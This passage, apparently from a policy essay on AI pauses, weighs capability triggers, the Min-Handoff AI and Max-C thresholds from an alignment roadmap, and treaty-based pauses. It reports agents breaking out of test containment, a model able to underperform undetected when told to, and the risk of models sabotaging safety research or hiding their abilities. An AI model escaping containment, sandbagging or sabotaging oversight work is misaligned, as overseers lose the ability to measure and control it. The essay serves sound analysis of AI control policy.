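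Events in 2026 came closer to both failures than this suggests. Agents broke out of a test environment, although there is no report that they copied themselves elsewhere, and when told to underperform, Astra could do so undetected. The researcher claimed only that a low trigger would go off first, and it probably would have. But these events are evidence against setting the trigger near the abilities of today's models, because they may already be able to interfere with the test.

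Even a test that works may come too late. If better algorithms soon let another group reach the same capability with fewer chips, the pause may not last long. The researcher replied that regulators should keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the rules as methods improve. Regulators could also order companies to withdraw released models that people had modified to exceed the limit, but this would not work once a developer had published a model for anyone to download.

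Much also depends on the rule for inconclusive tests. After a result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, developers could continue if the rule makes them stop only when a test shows danger, but they would have to stop if it requires them to show that a model is safe. Under the stricter rule, a pause might have begun by May 2026, when leading models exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

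OpenAI's statement in August was a step towards the stricter rule, because the company tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, without waiting for proof. This rule makes the problem easier because developers only have to notice when they no longer have good reason to think they are below the threshold, rather than find exactly where it is. The drawback is an earlier pause, particularly if models improve faster than tests do.

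### Stopping where AI becomes useful enough

Greenblatt and Larsen choose their stopping point, Min-Handoff AI, by how useful the models are. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives the reasoning. Control becomes infeasible once AI is capable enough, so people will eventually have to rely on AI systems to manage the risks. This is safest when those systems are only slightly more capable than the work requires.

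In some ways it is easier to judge whether an AI system does good safety research than whether it is dangerous. A company can give the system some safety research to do, which it would want to do anyway, but it can't safely test whether the system could take over by giving it the chance.

But a company could pass Min-Handoff AI without noticing. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* counts a model as having reached this level even if nobody has yet learned to get good work out of it. A model that deliberately did poor safety research would seem to need more capability, so the company would make it stronger. Even if the model is not sabotaging its work, safety research is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer, so the company might overrate or underrate it.

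Forecasts of the level are also very uncertain. Larsen gave a wide range for how much such systems would speed up AI research. The summary's author gave a median guess of about 40 times, with a one-in-five chance that the figure was below 15 and the same chance that it was above 100. A company that expected to stop at a fivefold speedup might have to continue to a fortyfold one.

The roadmap still needs a danger threshold. It calls this Max-C, the highest capability at which a company can keep a model under control at a reasonable cost. The plan is much safer if the company reaches Min-Handoff AI before Max-C, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect but are unsure about. The Hugging Face attack adds to the doubt, because agents escaped OpenAI's containment long before anyone was ready to hand safety research over to them. It isn't decisive, since OpenAI had removed some safeguards and could have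 isolated the test better. A company following the roadmap would have to show that its own containment works as its models improve, so it would still face the problem of measuring danger.

### Pausing without waiting for a particular capability

Some people conclude that a pause should not wait for a test or a level of capability. One supporter of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter saw it as a response to a race to build ever larger systems without reasonable assurance that they would be safe, not to any particular capability. The supporter wanted the pause to last until developers could demonstrate safety to someone outside the company, because a company that decides for itself when to resume is under the same competitive pressure that made it hurry.

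*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach on an international scale, proposing that countries delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. It includes an example treaty, a plan for introducing the restrictions in stages, and ways of finding existing AI chips so that inspectors can monitor them. Countries would start from their present position, without first having to agree on how far away the danger is.

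Pausing early removes the need to locate the threshold before stopping, but developers still have to locate it before they resume. Somebody must decide that the next system is safe enough, and the evidence will come from models weaker than the one they propose to build. If those models can hide their abilities or intentions, evidence that a system is safe may be no easier to trust than a test for danger. But a long pause lets researchers improve the tests while the models stay the same, whereas a company trying to stop at the last safe moment has to improve them while its models are changing and a rival is close behind.

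An immediate pause also gives up the extra value of late research. In the worked example, a pause many years ahead gains three points however poor the forecast is, compared with about nine for a pause timed by a forecast with a standard error of three months. A company with only one lead to use up would give up a great deal if its forecasts were that accurate. Countries that could pause for as long as they needed would give up much less, because they could let development continue in small steps and stop again whenever their tests became unreliable.
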